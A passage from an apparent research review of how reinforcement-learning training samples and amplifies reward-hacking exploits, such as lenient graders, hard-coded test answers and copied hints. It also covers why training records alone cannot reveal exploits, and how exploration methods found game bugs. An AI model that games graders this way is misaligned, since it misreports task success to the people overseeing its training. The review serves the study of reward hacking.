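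The phrase "let me verify" became rarer during training, even though about 15 of the 256 rollouts in each step would have contained it at the start and the grader accepted all of them. This is surprising if training reinforces any exploit it samples. One likely reason is that honest accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%, which cut the phrase's reward advantage over honest work from about 0.8 to 0.1. This explanation fits another experiment, in which the models no longer exploited "python" when the grader accepted it only half the time. An average reward of 0.5 is more than honest work earns at 20% accuracy, but less than it earns at 90%.

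Even the rarer phrases in this comparison appeared in at least 5% of responses, so the experiment provides little evidence about how long a policy takes to sample an exploit for the first time. In a separate run, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so it never sampled the exploit. Its accuracy rose much as it did with a perfect grader, although the loophole was open throughout.

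Egashira and colleagues also tried a grader that accepted any response within a certain range of lengths. The models exploited this most when the range was near 300. That was also their average length under a perfect grader, so ordinary training was already moving the policy towards the loophole.

### The arrival of the frequent

Biologists have derived almost the same waiting time for new traits in evolution. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, modelled traits that many different gene sequences can produce. In a large and varied population, the time until a trait has appeared with probability α is

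T = −ln(1 − α)/(NLμφ),

where N is the number of individuals, L is the length of the genome, μ is the mutation rate per letter, and φ is the share of mutations that produce the trait. NLμ is the number of new mutations per generation, so it corresponds to the number of rollouts per step, and φ corresponds to the exploit's propensity.

Differences in φ can be very large. Schaper and Louis simulated an evolving population of RNA molecules 20 letters long, which fold into 11,219 different shapes. Starting from one common shape, the population produced the most frequent alternatives within about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, over 42% of the shapes one mutation away from some sequence with the starting shape still hadn't appeared. Some shapes that are common overall couldn't be reached from the starting shape in a single mutation. Similarly, an exploit may be common in a model's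 training data but almost never follow a particular prompt.

In a smaller simulation, two shapes were both fitter than the original, but mutation produced one 45 times as often as the other. The frequent shape usually took over the population, even when the rare one was much fitter. Schaper and Louis call this the arrival of the frequent.

Origin-fixation models express the same idea as a product. Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution*, give the rate at which a mutation takes over as

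R = Nμπ,

where π is the probability that a single new copy of the mutation spreads through the whole population, and μ is now the rate of that particular mutation. If one mutation arises 30 times as often as another, it has a 30-fold head start, which a twofold difference in π can't make up. These are roughly the ranges in an experiment that Cano and colleagues describe, in which bacteria evolved resistance to the antibiotic rifampicin. The two mutations that evolved most often had only middling fitness.

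An experiment on another bacterium shows that mutation rates can cause such differences. One strain of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* nearly always recovered its ability to move through the same mutation, while another strain used many different ones. When researchers removed the first strain's mutational hotspot without changing any protein, it stopped relying on that mutation. Adding the hotspot to the other strain made it rely on the mutation too. Planting an exploit in a language model at a higher rate is a similar intervention.

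Evolution is only an analogy for reinforcement learning, but it plausibly suggests that when two exploits are both rare, the more common one may spread before the policy has sampled the other, even if the other earns more. Cano and colleagues report that mutation bias matters less as the supply of mutations grows, and that most of the decline occurs between 0.01 and 1 new mutations per generation. For a step with 256 rollouts, that range would correspond to propensities between about 0.004% and 0.4%. Above that range, the policy samples both exploits regularly, so their rewards should have more influence on which one spreads.

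As with valley crossing, the analogy is weaker after the first sample, because a rollout has no descendants. The policy usually has to sample the exploit several more times, so a higher sampling probability helps an exploit throughout its spread, and the first exploit to appear won't necessarily become the dominant one.

### Behaviour that the starting model lacks

If training can only amplify what the starting model already does, enough samples from that model would reveal every exploit that training could find. Researchers disagree about whether training only amplifies the reasoning ability a model already has, and their evidence is relevant to exploits too.

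In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the original models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

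*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 problems that a model failed before training when it always chose the most likely next word, but solved after training. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 randomly sampled attempts. The paper also reports that reasoning improved modestly when training continued for another 2,000 steps, so it only partly supports Yue and colleagues.

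Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object that pass@256 is a poor measure of what training adds. A problem with a success rate of one in eight already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 1, so further training on it can't raise the score, but training can lower the score on other problems, which may hide real gains. They found that some problems the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, while a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable.

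The new successes don't prove that training created solutions the model could not already produce. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 28% chance of producing 256 failures in a row, so some of the "unsolvable" problems were probably solvable, but only rarely. A softmax policy gives every response some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve any problem that has a solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random words would eventually spell out a correct solution. Predicting exploits therefore means predicting whether the behaviour will appear within a practical number of samples.

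A second experiment by Chen and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the rule that training reinforces only what it samples. They updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, and its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above that of the original model. GRPO would learn nothing from such groups because it subtracts the group's average reward, but this method gave each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the average. Making the sampled failures less likely necessarily makes other responses more likely, including correct ones that had not been sampled. An exploit that had not been sampled could become more likely in the same way.

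Training can also make an unsampled exploit more likely by reinforcing something related to it. In Prime Intellect's "Tuesday" run, "iron" became 20 points more common without earning any reward itself. A single example from outside the model's own samples can also make a behaviour more likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used a little guidance from a teacher on problems that the model always failed. Once some rollouts succeeded, ordinary reinforcement took over. So a very low propensity in the starting policy is good evidence that an exploit won't appear early, but weaker evidence that it won't appear later in a long run.

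In *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, Alex Turner argues more broadly that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and doesn't automatically become the agent's goal. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting away rubbish. Training strengthens the robot's habits of finding and moving rubbish. If the robot never presses the button itself, training never strengthens button-pressing, and the robot may have no reason to press it even if it understands what the button does.

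Turner's argument is convincing for exploits that a policy would find only by setting out to get reward. It is less convincing for exploits that a policy can find by accident. A model can start a response with "Certainly" without any notion of reward, and a grader that accepts the word can still reinforce it. Whether a policy samples an exploit like this depends on its propensity to produce the behavior.

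Pretraining can make the first exploit far more likely than random exploration would, because the training data may include programs that hard-code answers, discussions of weak test suites and descriptions of reward hacking. A model that reasons about its grader could also assemble an unfamiliar exploit deliberately. Fine-tuning on examples that contain exploits can make them more likely still. But a model won't necessarily produce an exploit just because its training data covered it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had presumably seen the word "python", and Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which only two of eight models learned to overwrite their tests without prior exposure to hacking examples.

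## How a sampled exploit spreads through the policy

Once the grader accepts an exploit, the next update usually makes it more likely, by an amount that depends on the other rollouts in its group. Whether the exploit then becomes the policy's dominant behaviour depends on how often the policy solves the task as intended and on how the grader scores the same behaviour on other prompts.

### The advantage of a lone exploit

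GRPO gives each rollout the group-normalised advantage

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose every reward is 0 or 1 and the grader accepts k of the G rollouts in a group. The average is then k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, so each accepted rollout has an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each rejected one has −√(k/(G − k)). For a group of eight, this gives:

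| Accepted rollouts | Advantage of each accepted rollout | Advantage of each rejected rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

In a group of eight rollouts, an exploit that is the only success has an advantage of 2.65. If six honest solutions also succeed, the exploit's advantage is 0.38, one seventh as much. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the group's whole update equals the standard deviation of its rewards multiplied by the contrast between accepted and rejected rollouts. The standard deviation is 0.33 with either one or seven successes, but the successes share the upward push equally, so the exploit gets all of it when it succeeds alone and a seventh of it when there are seven successes.

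Exploits get the strongest reinforcement on the problems that the policy is worst at solving honestly. In a group of eight, a single exploit has an expected advantage of 2.35 on a problem that the policy solves honestly 5% of the time, 1.37 at 30% and 0.42 at 80%. These values are averages over the number of honest successes in the group, which varies by chance.

Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, has the same sevenfold difference, with advantages of 0.875 and 0.125. But the division gives hard problems more weight relative to moderately hard ones. A lone success counts 2.65 times as much as each of four successes with the division, and 1.75 times as much without it. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that dropping the division also shrinks the lone success's advantage to about a third of its size.

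An exploit can also produce an update where there would otherwise be none. Bay and Yearick used the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B on 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate that in 44% of groups of eight, every attempt would get the same reward, so the group would produce no update. If one attempt in an all-failure group were instead an accepted exploit, it would receive the largest possible advantage.

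Group size limits how large this advantage can be. In very large groups, a success with probability p has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), according to a formula in *SPPO* (2026). That is about 10 for a success rate of 1%. A group of eight can't give more than 2.65, and a group of 64 can't give more than 7.9, because a lone success raises the average that GRPO compares it with. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this kind of bias without removing it.

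As successes become common, their advantages shrink towards zero and the few remaining failures get large negative ones. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) observed this pattern in GRPO training. If seven of eight rollouts use the exploit and the eighth is a failed honest attempt, the honest attempt has an advantage of −2.65, which penalises it as strongly as the first exploit was rewarded.

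### Training as a filter

Within a group, an accepted exploit and an honest solution have exactly the same advantage. This suggests a simple null model in which training raises the probability of everything the grader accepts by the same factor. The model is exact for the best policy under a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from its starting distribution. For each response to a given prompt, that policy satisfies

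new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/β),

where β is the weight of the penalty. Two responses with the same reward keep their relative odds, whatever the value of β.

Suppose a policy starts with 6% honest successes, 2% exploits and 92% failures on some prompt. With β = 0.2, the best policy produces 70% honest successes, 23% exploits and 7% failures. The hack rate rises almost twelvefold, but exploits still make up 25% of accepted responses, as they did at the start. A rising hack rate alone therefore doesn't show that training favours an exploit over honest work. If the policy started with 2% exploits and no honest successes, the best policy at the same β would produce about 75% exploits and 25% failures.

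Some real training runs look much like this. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three small language models on 250 programming tasks and graded their programs with either the original tests (about three per task) or about a hundred different tests per task. In the main model's runs with the original tests, the share of accepted programs that failed the larger suite was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. This share fell slightly in the second model and was flat in the third. An audit of the main model's runs found that about 48% of these programs were incorrect. The others failed for reasons such as faults in the larger suite.

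The share stayed flat even though exploits had many opportunities to spread. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the larger suite, so all the positive reinforcement went to programs that failed it. Zhang also sampled the untrained models on 11 persistent errors and kept only the programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. For nine of the errors, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these programs as after training. This fits the filter model well, although the evidence is limited to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

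The filter model fits the LeetCode runs of Deng and colleagues less well. In those runs, hard-coding overtook partly correct algorithms that earned the same reward, whereas a pure filter would have kept the ratio between the two constant on each problem.

### Competition between equally rewarded responses

Ordinary gradient training doesn't preserve these ratios, even on a single prompt. For a softmax policy with one honest solution and one exploit, the plain gradient gives

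growth of ln(exploit/honest) ∝ (1 − pass rate) × (probability of exploit − probability of honest solution),

where the pass rate is the probability that the grader accepts a response. The more common of the two responses pulls ahead, because the update is larger for responses that the policy samples more often. The effect fades as the pass rate approaches 100%.

We can follow this equation until the grader accepts 99% of responses and compare the result with the filter:

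| Honest successes at the start | Exploits at the start | Exploit's share of accepted responses, filter | Same share, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2% | 25% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 2% | 67% | 98% |

The exploit starts at 2% and earns the same reward in both rows. It almost disappears when honest success is three times as common, and almost takes over when honest success is half as common. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how fast the average update moves the policy, but not the path it takes, because all accepted responses to a prompt still have the same expected advantage.

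### Prompts that accept an error and prompts that reject it

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update on one prompt can make an exploit more or less likely on others. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) isolated this effect in a task small enough to calculate every probability exactly. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters multiplied pairs of digits from 2 to 9, which gave 64 problems. It answered each problem with one of the 100 two-digit strings from "00" to "99", and the grader accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer.

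The experiment varied the universality of the error, which is the share of prompts for which the grader accepts the same wrong answer. This ranged from a different wrong answer for each prompt to the same one for all 64. The grader's false-positive rate stayed constant because it always accepted exactly one of the 99 wrong answers to each prompt.

To see why universality matters, consider the push that each prompt gives to one particular wrong answer. In simplified form, it is

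coupling × (probability of the wrong answer on that prompt) × (its reward there − the pass rate there).

The coupling measures how strongly an update on that prompt carries over to the prompt of interest. If the pass rate is 60%, a prompt that accepts the answer raises its probability in proportion to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and a prompt that rejects the answer lowers its probability in proportion to 0.6. If the couplings and probabilities are the same everywhere, these effects balance when the answer's universality equals the pass rate. A wrong answer that 48 of the 64 prompts accept would gain probability from sharing until the pass rate reached 75%, and would then start to lose it.

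In practice, the probabilities and couplings differ across prompts, so counting prompts isn't enough. The relevant share is the fraction of the wrong answer's probability, weighted by coupling, that falls on prompts that accept it. Prompts that would reject an error do little to reduce its probability if the error almost never appears on them.

Li and colleagues measured the hack fraction, the exploit's share of accepted responses, averaged over prompts. It was 0.128 before training. After training, it averaged 0.025 when each wrong answer worked on only one prompt and 0.160 when one wrong answer worked on every prompt. True accuracy was 97% in the first case and 84% in the second. Sharing had suppressed the errors that worked on a single prompt.

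The evidence for amplification at the other extreme is weak in these particular runs. The ten final hack fractions ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, with a median of 0.11, which is below the starting value. Without the highest run, the mean would also fall to 0.11. Amplification is much clearer at higher learning rates and in runs that used GRPO with sampled groups of eight:

| Training method | Learning rate | Change in hack fraction, error accepted on one prompt | Change, error accepted on all prompts |
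|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Exact gradients | 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Exact gradients | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Exact gradients | 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO | 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 |
| GRPO | 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| GRPO | 0.003 | −0.077 | +0.869 |

The universal error did better than the single-prompt error in every row, but the learning rate determined whether either grew. With exact gradients, the three highest learning rates in the table all brought the proxy reward on the universal error to almost 1, so you can't tell from the final reward that their hack fractions differ so much.

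The effect of universality disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the network. With an error that worked everywhere, the hack fraction fell by 0.090 and accuracy stayed at 96%. This is strong evidence that the shared weights caused the effect. In another test, they removed either one universal error or an equal number of scattered errors from the grader. True accuracy was 8 or 38 percentage points higher, depending on the learning rate, when they removed the universal error than when they removed the scattered ones.

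A KL penalty brought training closer to the filter model, as the theory predicts, but didn't always improve results. For errors accepted on one prompt, a strong penalty kept the hack fraction at its starting value and reduced true accuracy from 98% to 82%, because it also prevented training from suppressing the errors.

These results suggest an explanation for the difference between the two coding studies. Zhang's false positives were wrong programs for particular tasks. A policy is unlikely to write such a program for another task, so training on other prompts would hardly change its probability. Hard-coding the visible answers works on every problem in Deng and colleagues' environment, so success on one problem can make it more likely on all the others, while each partly correct algorithm fits only its own problem. Li and colleagues propose a similar explanation for why studies disagree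 about whether training amplifies exploits, but nobody has yet measured the weighted share in a real language model.

The theory is also incomplete for the paper's own small network, because it covers only the pushes on identical wrong answers, and other effects of sharing were about as large. Its prediction had the right sign for 93% of averages over prompts, but for only 70% of individual prompts. In a language model, the shared error would often be a way of solving problems rather than an identical string, so the couplings would be harder to measure.

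### A condition for growth

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition that covers all prompts at once. They divide responses into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N), and assume that the grader never rejects a correct response. Let p be the overall probability of acceptance and q the share of accepted responses that are exploits. For each group, let s be the direction in weight space that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Under exact gradient ascent,

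growth of ln(q/(1 − q)) = p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²].

The exploits' share grows exactly when the bracket is positive. Exploits contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so the second term, the hack bias, is never negative, and it increases with q if the directions stay the same.

The first term is the correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the changes that raise the probability of correct responses relative to rejected ones also raise the probability of exploits relative to correct responses. For example, if writing shorter programs helps a model avoid errors, and hard-coded programs are shorter than correct solutions, then learning to write shorter programs could increase the probability of hard-coded programs more than that of correct solutions. When the leakage is negative, learning the task makes exploits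 less likely relative to correct responses.

For a softmax policy with one response in each group, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q. The exploit's share then grows only if q is above one half, as in the single-prompt competition. In a network, the leakage can raise or lower this threshold. If the leakage is positive, even a very rare exploit becomes more common relative to honest work.

A policy can get better at the task even as exploits make up a growing share of its accepted responses. If acceptance rises from 20% to 80% while the exploits' share rises from 10% to 30%, correct responses increase from 18% to 56% of the total. Correct responses decline only when the growth in the exploits' share outweighs the gain in acceptance. In a simple simulated task, Moya and colleagues found that correctness improved when exploits started at 10% of accepted responses, improved and then declined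 when they started at 30%, and declined throughout when they started at 50%.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits according to given rules, with a grader that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it was an exploit. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct answers and copied hints, plus some rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

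A pure filter would have kept the initial mix of correct answers and copied hints on each prompt. Copying may have taken over because it works the same way on every prompt, while answering correctly requires applying the rules to different digits. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and equal numbers of examples don't guarantee that the model initially produced both kinds of answer equally often.

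The growth condition applies only to the current policy. The directions and the value of q change with every update, so a positive result at the start doesn't guarantee that the exploit will take over. The condition also assumes exact gradients, and the learning-rate results of Li and colleagues show how much the outcome can change with the larger steps used in practice.

### What the training record cannot reveal

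Calculating q requires knowing which accepted responses are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that this can't be determined from the training record alone, even if it includes every prompt, response, reward, gradient and set of weights.

Suppose two worlds have the same grader, starting policy and random choices, but every accepted response is correct in the first, while some are exploits in the second. The algorithm uses only the grader's rewards, so it samples the same responses and makes the same updates in both worlds, and the training records are identical. A monitor that uses only the training record must therefore raise the alarm in both worlds or in neither, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

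Knowing that exploits exist doesn't help identify which accepted responses are exploits. The record would be the same if the labels "correct" and "incorrect" were swapped on every response the grader accepts, so any guess about a particular accepted response is wrong in one of the two cases. For the same reason, no adjustment to training based only on the record, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer exploits without risking fewer correct responses.

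The proof rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible definition of correctness, but monitors may still work in some cases. Someone who understands the grid-colouring problem can see that a program with a few stored answers and zeros everywhere else is wrong, because they have knowledge of the task that the proof excludes. A larger test suite, like Zhang's, also adds information about correctness.

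Checking even some of the accepted answers can help a lot. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues checked a random quarter of them and used the results to push training away from the exploits. Final correctness was 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer. True labels were easy to obtain in this task, but they won't be for many real tasks.

### A fixed score and a changing growth rate

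In the single-prompt example, the same exploit, with the same score and the same 2% starting rate, ended up with either 1.5% or 98% of accepted responses, depending only on how common honest success was. A landscape of behaviours, in which each response has a fixed height, doesn't explain this difference, because an exploit and an honest solution that both earn full marks are equally high.

This resembles frequency-dependent selection in biology, where a trait's success depends on how common it and its rivals are. An exploit's success also depends on which behaviors are rewarded on other prompts. As the policy improves at honest work, an exploit can lose its advantage even if the grader still gives it the same reward. The balance between exploits can shift similarly, which is one way a second exploit can overtake the first.

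Expected reward is still a fixed function of the weights as long as the grader and the prompts don't change. Exact gradient ascent always increases it, and an exploit's growth rate depends on the direction of the gradient at the current weights. But many policies can share the maximum reward, because once the grader accepts every response a policy produces, any mixture of exploits and correct solutions earns the same reward. Which mixture training reaches depends on the starting policy and the path the weights take. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a threefold change in the learning rate was enough to move the end point from mostly correct answers to mostly exploits.

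## What exploration methods change

Exploration methods make a policy try behaviour that it would otherwise rarely or never produce. Researchers developed most of them for video games and simulated robots, where useful rewards can be very rare. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods that researchers now apply to language models, including temperature sampling, entropy bonuses, curiosity-style bonuses, tree search and curricula.

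The methods change different parts of training, so they help with different obstacles:

| Method | What it changes | Likely effect on finding an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions, higher temperature | Sampling | Shortens the wait if the exploit is a few unusual choices away |
| Entropy bonus | Reward | Keeps rare behaviour from disappearing; adds a slight slope to a plateau |
| Curiosity bonus (reward for unfamiliar situations) | Reward | Adds a temporary slope to a plateau; can offset the loss in a valley |
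| Novelty search (selection for unusual behaviour) | Population and selection | Crosses valleys because it ignores the score |
| Go-Explore (restarts from saved situations) | Starting point | Shortens the wait for long sequences; crosses valleys |
| Evolution strategies (random changes to the weights) | Sampling and population | Smooths out narrow valleys, and narrow peaks too |

### Random actions, temperature and entropy

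The simplest method, ε-greedy exploration, takes a random action a small fraction of the time. This can find a reward one or two actions away, but almost never one that requires a long sequence of specific actions. A standard example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. To earn the first reward, the player must climb down two ladders, make several jumps, avoid an enemy and climb another ladder to a key. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the DQN algorithm with ε-greedy exploration scored 0 after 200 million frames.

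Language models explore mainly through the sampling temperature. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 makes unlikely words more likely. Suppose an exploit starts with a word that has a probability of 0.1%, and one other word has the remaining 99.9%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 raises the first word's probability to about 1%.

But a higher temperature also causes the model to make more mistakes in the rest of the response. If each later word originally had a 0.1% chance of being an error that ruins the exploit, that chance also rises to about 1%. The probability of a complete exploit then increases by only about 65% with 200 later words, and falls to about a ninth of its original value with 500. A higher temperature can therefore lead the model to find a short exploit sooner and a long one later.

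Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, make a similar argument about entropy bonuses. A language model chooses from about 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at each step, compared with about ten actions in an Atari game, and few of those tokens make sense at any point. An ordinary entropy bonus spreads probability over all of them. If it moves a total probability of ε to useless tokens at each step, a response of T tokens stays coherent with probability

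(1 − ε)^T.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. On competition mathematics, mild bonuses improved accuracy when responses were limited to 512 tokens, but every bonus tested reduced it at limits of 4,096 tokens or more. On Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, a bonus with a weight of 0.01 reduced accuracy by 30 percentage points at a limit of 32 tokens. At 512 tokens, the reduction was 64.1 points, which left the model with almost no accuracy.

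Huang and colleagues' alternative, trust region entropy, rewards randomness only among plausible tokens, such as the smallest set with a combined probability of 99%. This raised accuracy from 57.0% to 58.3% on the mathematics problems and from 64.1% to 67.0% on Countdown. They treat the reward as correct and do not study reward hacking, so the effect on exploits has to be inferred. An exploit that starts with a 5% token would probably benefit, but a 0.1% token would usually fall outside the set, so an exploit that starts with one would get no direct help.

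Entropy bonuses do little to speed up a very rare exploit on a plateau, but they may be more useful for preserving rare behaviour. In ordinary training on the mathematics problems, the average probability of the most likely token rose to nearly 0.99. With trust region entropy, it stayed around 0.92, which left more probability for other tokens.

### Curiosity bonuses

A common curiosity bonus is random network distillation (RND), which uses two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict its output in the situations that the agent visits. The bonus in situation s is the prediction error:

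bonus(s) = ‖prediction(s) − target(s)‖².

Prediction error is usually large in unfamiliar situations and shrinks as the agent revisits them. Where the task reward is flat, a bonus based on this error temporarily rewards the agent for reaching anything new, whether or not it leads to an exploit.

The bonus can also offset the reward lost by taking a step. In the two-step coding example, step A, which saves the expected answers to a file, initially lowers average reward by about 0.095. A bonus larger than this loss for creating an unfamiliar file would make training favour step A, but only until such files become familiar. If the policy has not by then learned step B, which reads the file, training would start to suppress step A again.

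Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, adapted curiosity to language models. They first tried counting how often the model produced similar responses, but most responses fell into the same or neighbouring categories. They then used perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds its own response. An unlimited bonus of this kind could itself cause reward hacking, because the model could earn it by writing improbable nonsense. They therefore capped it relative to the original reward r:

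new reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × surprise),

where surprise is the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens, and ω, κ and α control the size of the bonus.

Dai and colleagues prove that this bonus gives surprising correct responses a larger relative increase in probability than familiar ones. In the proof, "correct" means that the grader accepts the response, so the result also covers exploits. A rare accepted response would gain more than a common one, whether it is an exploit or an honest solution. This partly offsets plain gradient training's tendency to favour whichever accepted response is already more common.

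### Novelty search and the deceptive maze

Novelty search ignores the task reward altogether. It keeps a population of policies and an archive of past behaviour, and selects the policies that behave least like the others. In the classic demonstration, *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through two mazes. In the harder maze, some dead ends were close to the exit in a straight line, but the robot had to move away from the exit to reach it. Selecting robots for how close they finished to the exit solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, while selecting them for finishing in new places solved it in 39.

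The dead end is a local peak in the score, and novelty search can leave it because it doesn't penalize moving away from the exit. An exploit that can be reached only through lower-reward behaviour could be accessible in the same way. But novelty search wouldn't make the exploit dominant, because a behaviour stops being novel once it is common. Another stage of training would have to reinforce the exploit for its reward.

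The result also depends on how the experimenter describes behaviour. For a robot, the final position may be enough. For a program, a description that records only which tests pass wouldn't distinguish a genuine solution from a list of stored answers if both pass the same tests. After finding the genuine solution, novelty search would have no pressure to find the stored answers.

In *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search*, Gašperov and Đurasević (2023) analyse a landscape that maps weights to behaviour instead of to a score. They note that ruggedness isn't necessarily a hindrance in this kind of search, because it gives the search more variety to select from.

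They also propose a counterpart to local optima, based on the ratio

difference among a policy's offspring / difference between the policy and its offspring.

If the ratio is low, the policy looks novel compared with its neighbours, but its offspring are much alike. Gašperov and Đurasević suspect that novelty search tends to select such policies even though they lead to little further variety. Novelty search may therefore have its own traps, even if it avoids those in the reward landscape.

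### Go-Explore and bugs in *Montezuma's Revenge*

Go-Explore changes where each attempt starts. It groups similar situations into cells, for example by shrinking the game's image until similar frames match, and stores a route to each cell. It then repeatedly picks a stored cell, returns there, explores with random actions and adds any new cells to the archive. In a simulator, it can return by restoring a saved state instead of replaying the route.

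Suppose a reward requires ten steps in a row, and a random attempt gets each step right 10% of the time. An agent that starts from the beginning every time would need 10 billion attempts on average, while one that always returns to the furthest point it has reached would need about 100. The second figure is a best case, because it assumes that the archive stores each successful step as a new cell and that the search always picks the furthest cell.

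Go-Explore can also cross valleys, because it stores new cells even when their scores are lower. In the coding example, it could save the state after step A and try step B repeatedly from there. With starting probabilities of 2% and 1%, the first complete exploit would take about 150 attempts on average instead of 5,000, and the penalty for step A wouldn't matter. Ordinary policy training has no equivalent of this saved state, which serves the same function as a family of carriers in the biological model.

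*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and got a reward only if it succeeded. PPO didn't find any rewards in a billion frames, and neither did an agent with a bonus for visiting rare cells, even though it used the same cells as Go-Explore. Go-Explore found successful routes for all four shelves with about a fiftieth as many frames. Its final policies for *Montezuma's Revenge* averaged 43,791 points, compared with the previous best of 11,618.

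Go-Explore also found exploits. While searching for high scores in *Montezuma's Revenge*, it encountered a bug known as the treasure room curse (*Go-Explore*, 2019). According to Atari Compendium's *Montezuma's Revenge* tips page, a player who keeps pushing against the right-hand wall after entering the treasure room won't fall through the floor. The player can then collect unlimited treasure but can't leave the room.

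*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) combines restarts with a curiosity signal. The method takes random actions in a population of game copies and restarts failed copies from the one with the highest score, breaking ties by RND error. On hard-exploration tasks, it found high-scoring routes in about a tenth as many steps as agents trained on curiosity bonuses. A search like this would tend to build on any bug that raised the score. Clear reports of exploits by agents trained on curiosity bonuses are harder to find.

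Expert demonstrations, like exploration methods, can lead an agent to bugs in Montezuma's Revenge. In *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezumas Revenge* (2018), an agent that learned partly from expert play sometimes exploited a previously unreported bug and scored up to 804,900 points. The demonstrations took it far into the game, where it could encounter bugs that a random player would never reach. Game developers have also tried using Go-Explore to find places that players shouldn't be able to reach.

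### Evolution strategies and the *Q\*bert* bug

Evolution strategies explore by changing a policy's weights instead of its individual actions. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) added random noise to a network with 1.7 million weights to create 798 variants per update. Each variant played a game, and the next network was a weighted average of the best 50. The update uses only the ranking of the scores, so the method doesn't need a gradient.

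In *Q\*bert*, a game about jumping between platforms, the method found two ways to score without playing as intended. In one, the character repeatedly jumped off the edge to lure an enemy to its death, which earned enough points to replace the lost life. In the other, the character finished the first level and then jumped around in a seemingly random way. The game didn't advance, but the platforms began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million.

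*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) puts the previous record at about 24,000 and reports that even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know of the bug.

The discovery wasn't reliable. The best of three training runs averaged 263,242 points over 30 test games, but the other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137. Even the best policy scored low in 22 of its 30 games. A related evolution strategy didn't average more than 12,775 in any of its three runs. In two other games, *Seaquest* and *Enduro*, most runs of both methods settled on similar, mediocre strategies.

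Chrabaszcz and colleagues also kept the original scores, whereas reinforcement learning experiments sometimes limit the size of each reward. Keeping the original scores increases the incentive to exploit a bug worth a huge number of points, so the *Q\*bert* result can't be attributed to exploration alone.

Evolution strategies can also make exploits less likely. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter language model for matching the length of a very short correct answer, whether or not the response was correct. Models trained using GRPO with no KL penalty, or a very weak one, sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Models trained using the evolution strategy reached similar rewards with no KL penalty and produced no such hacks.

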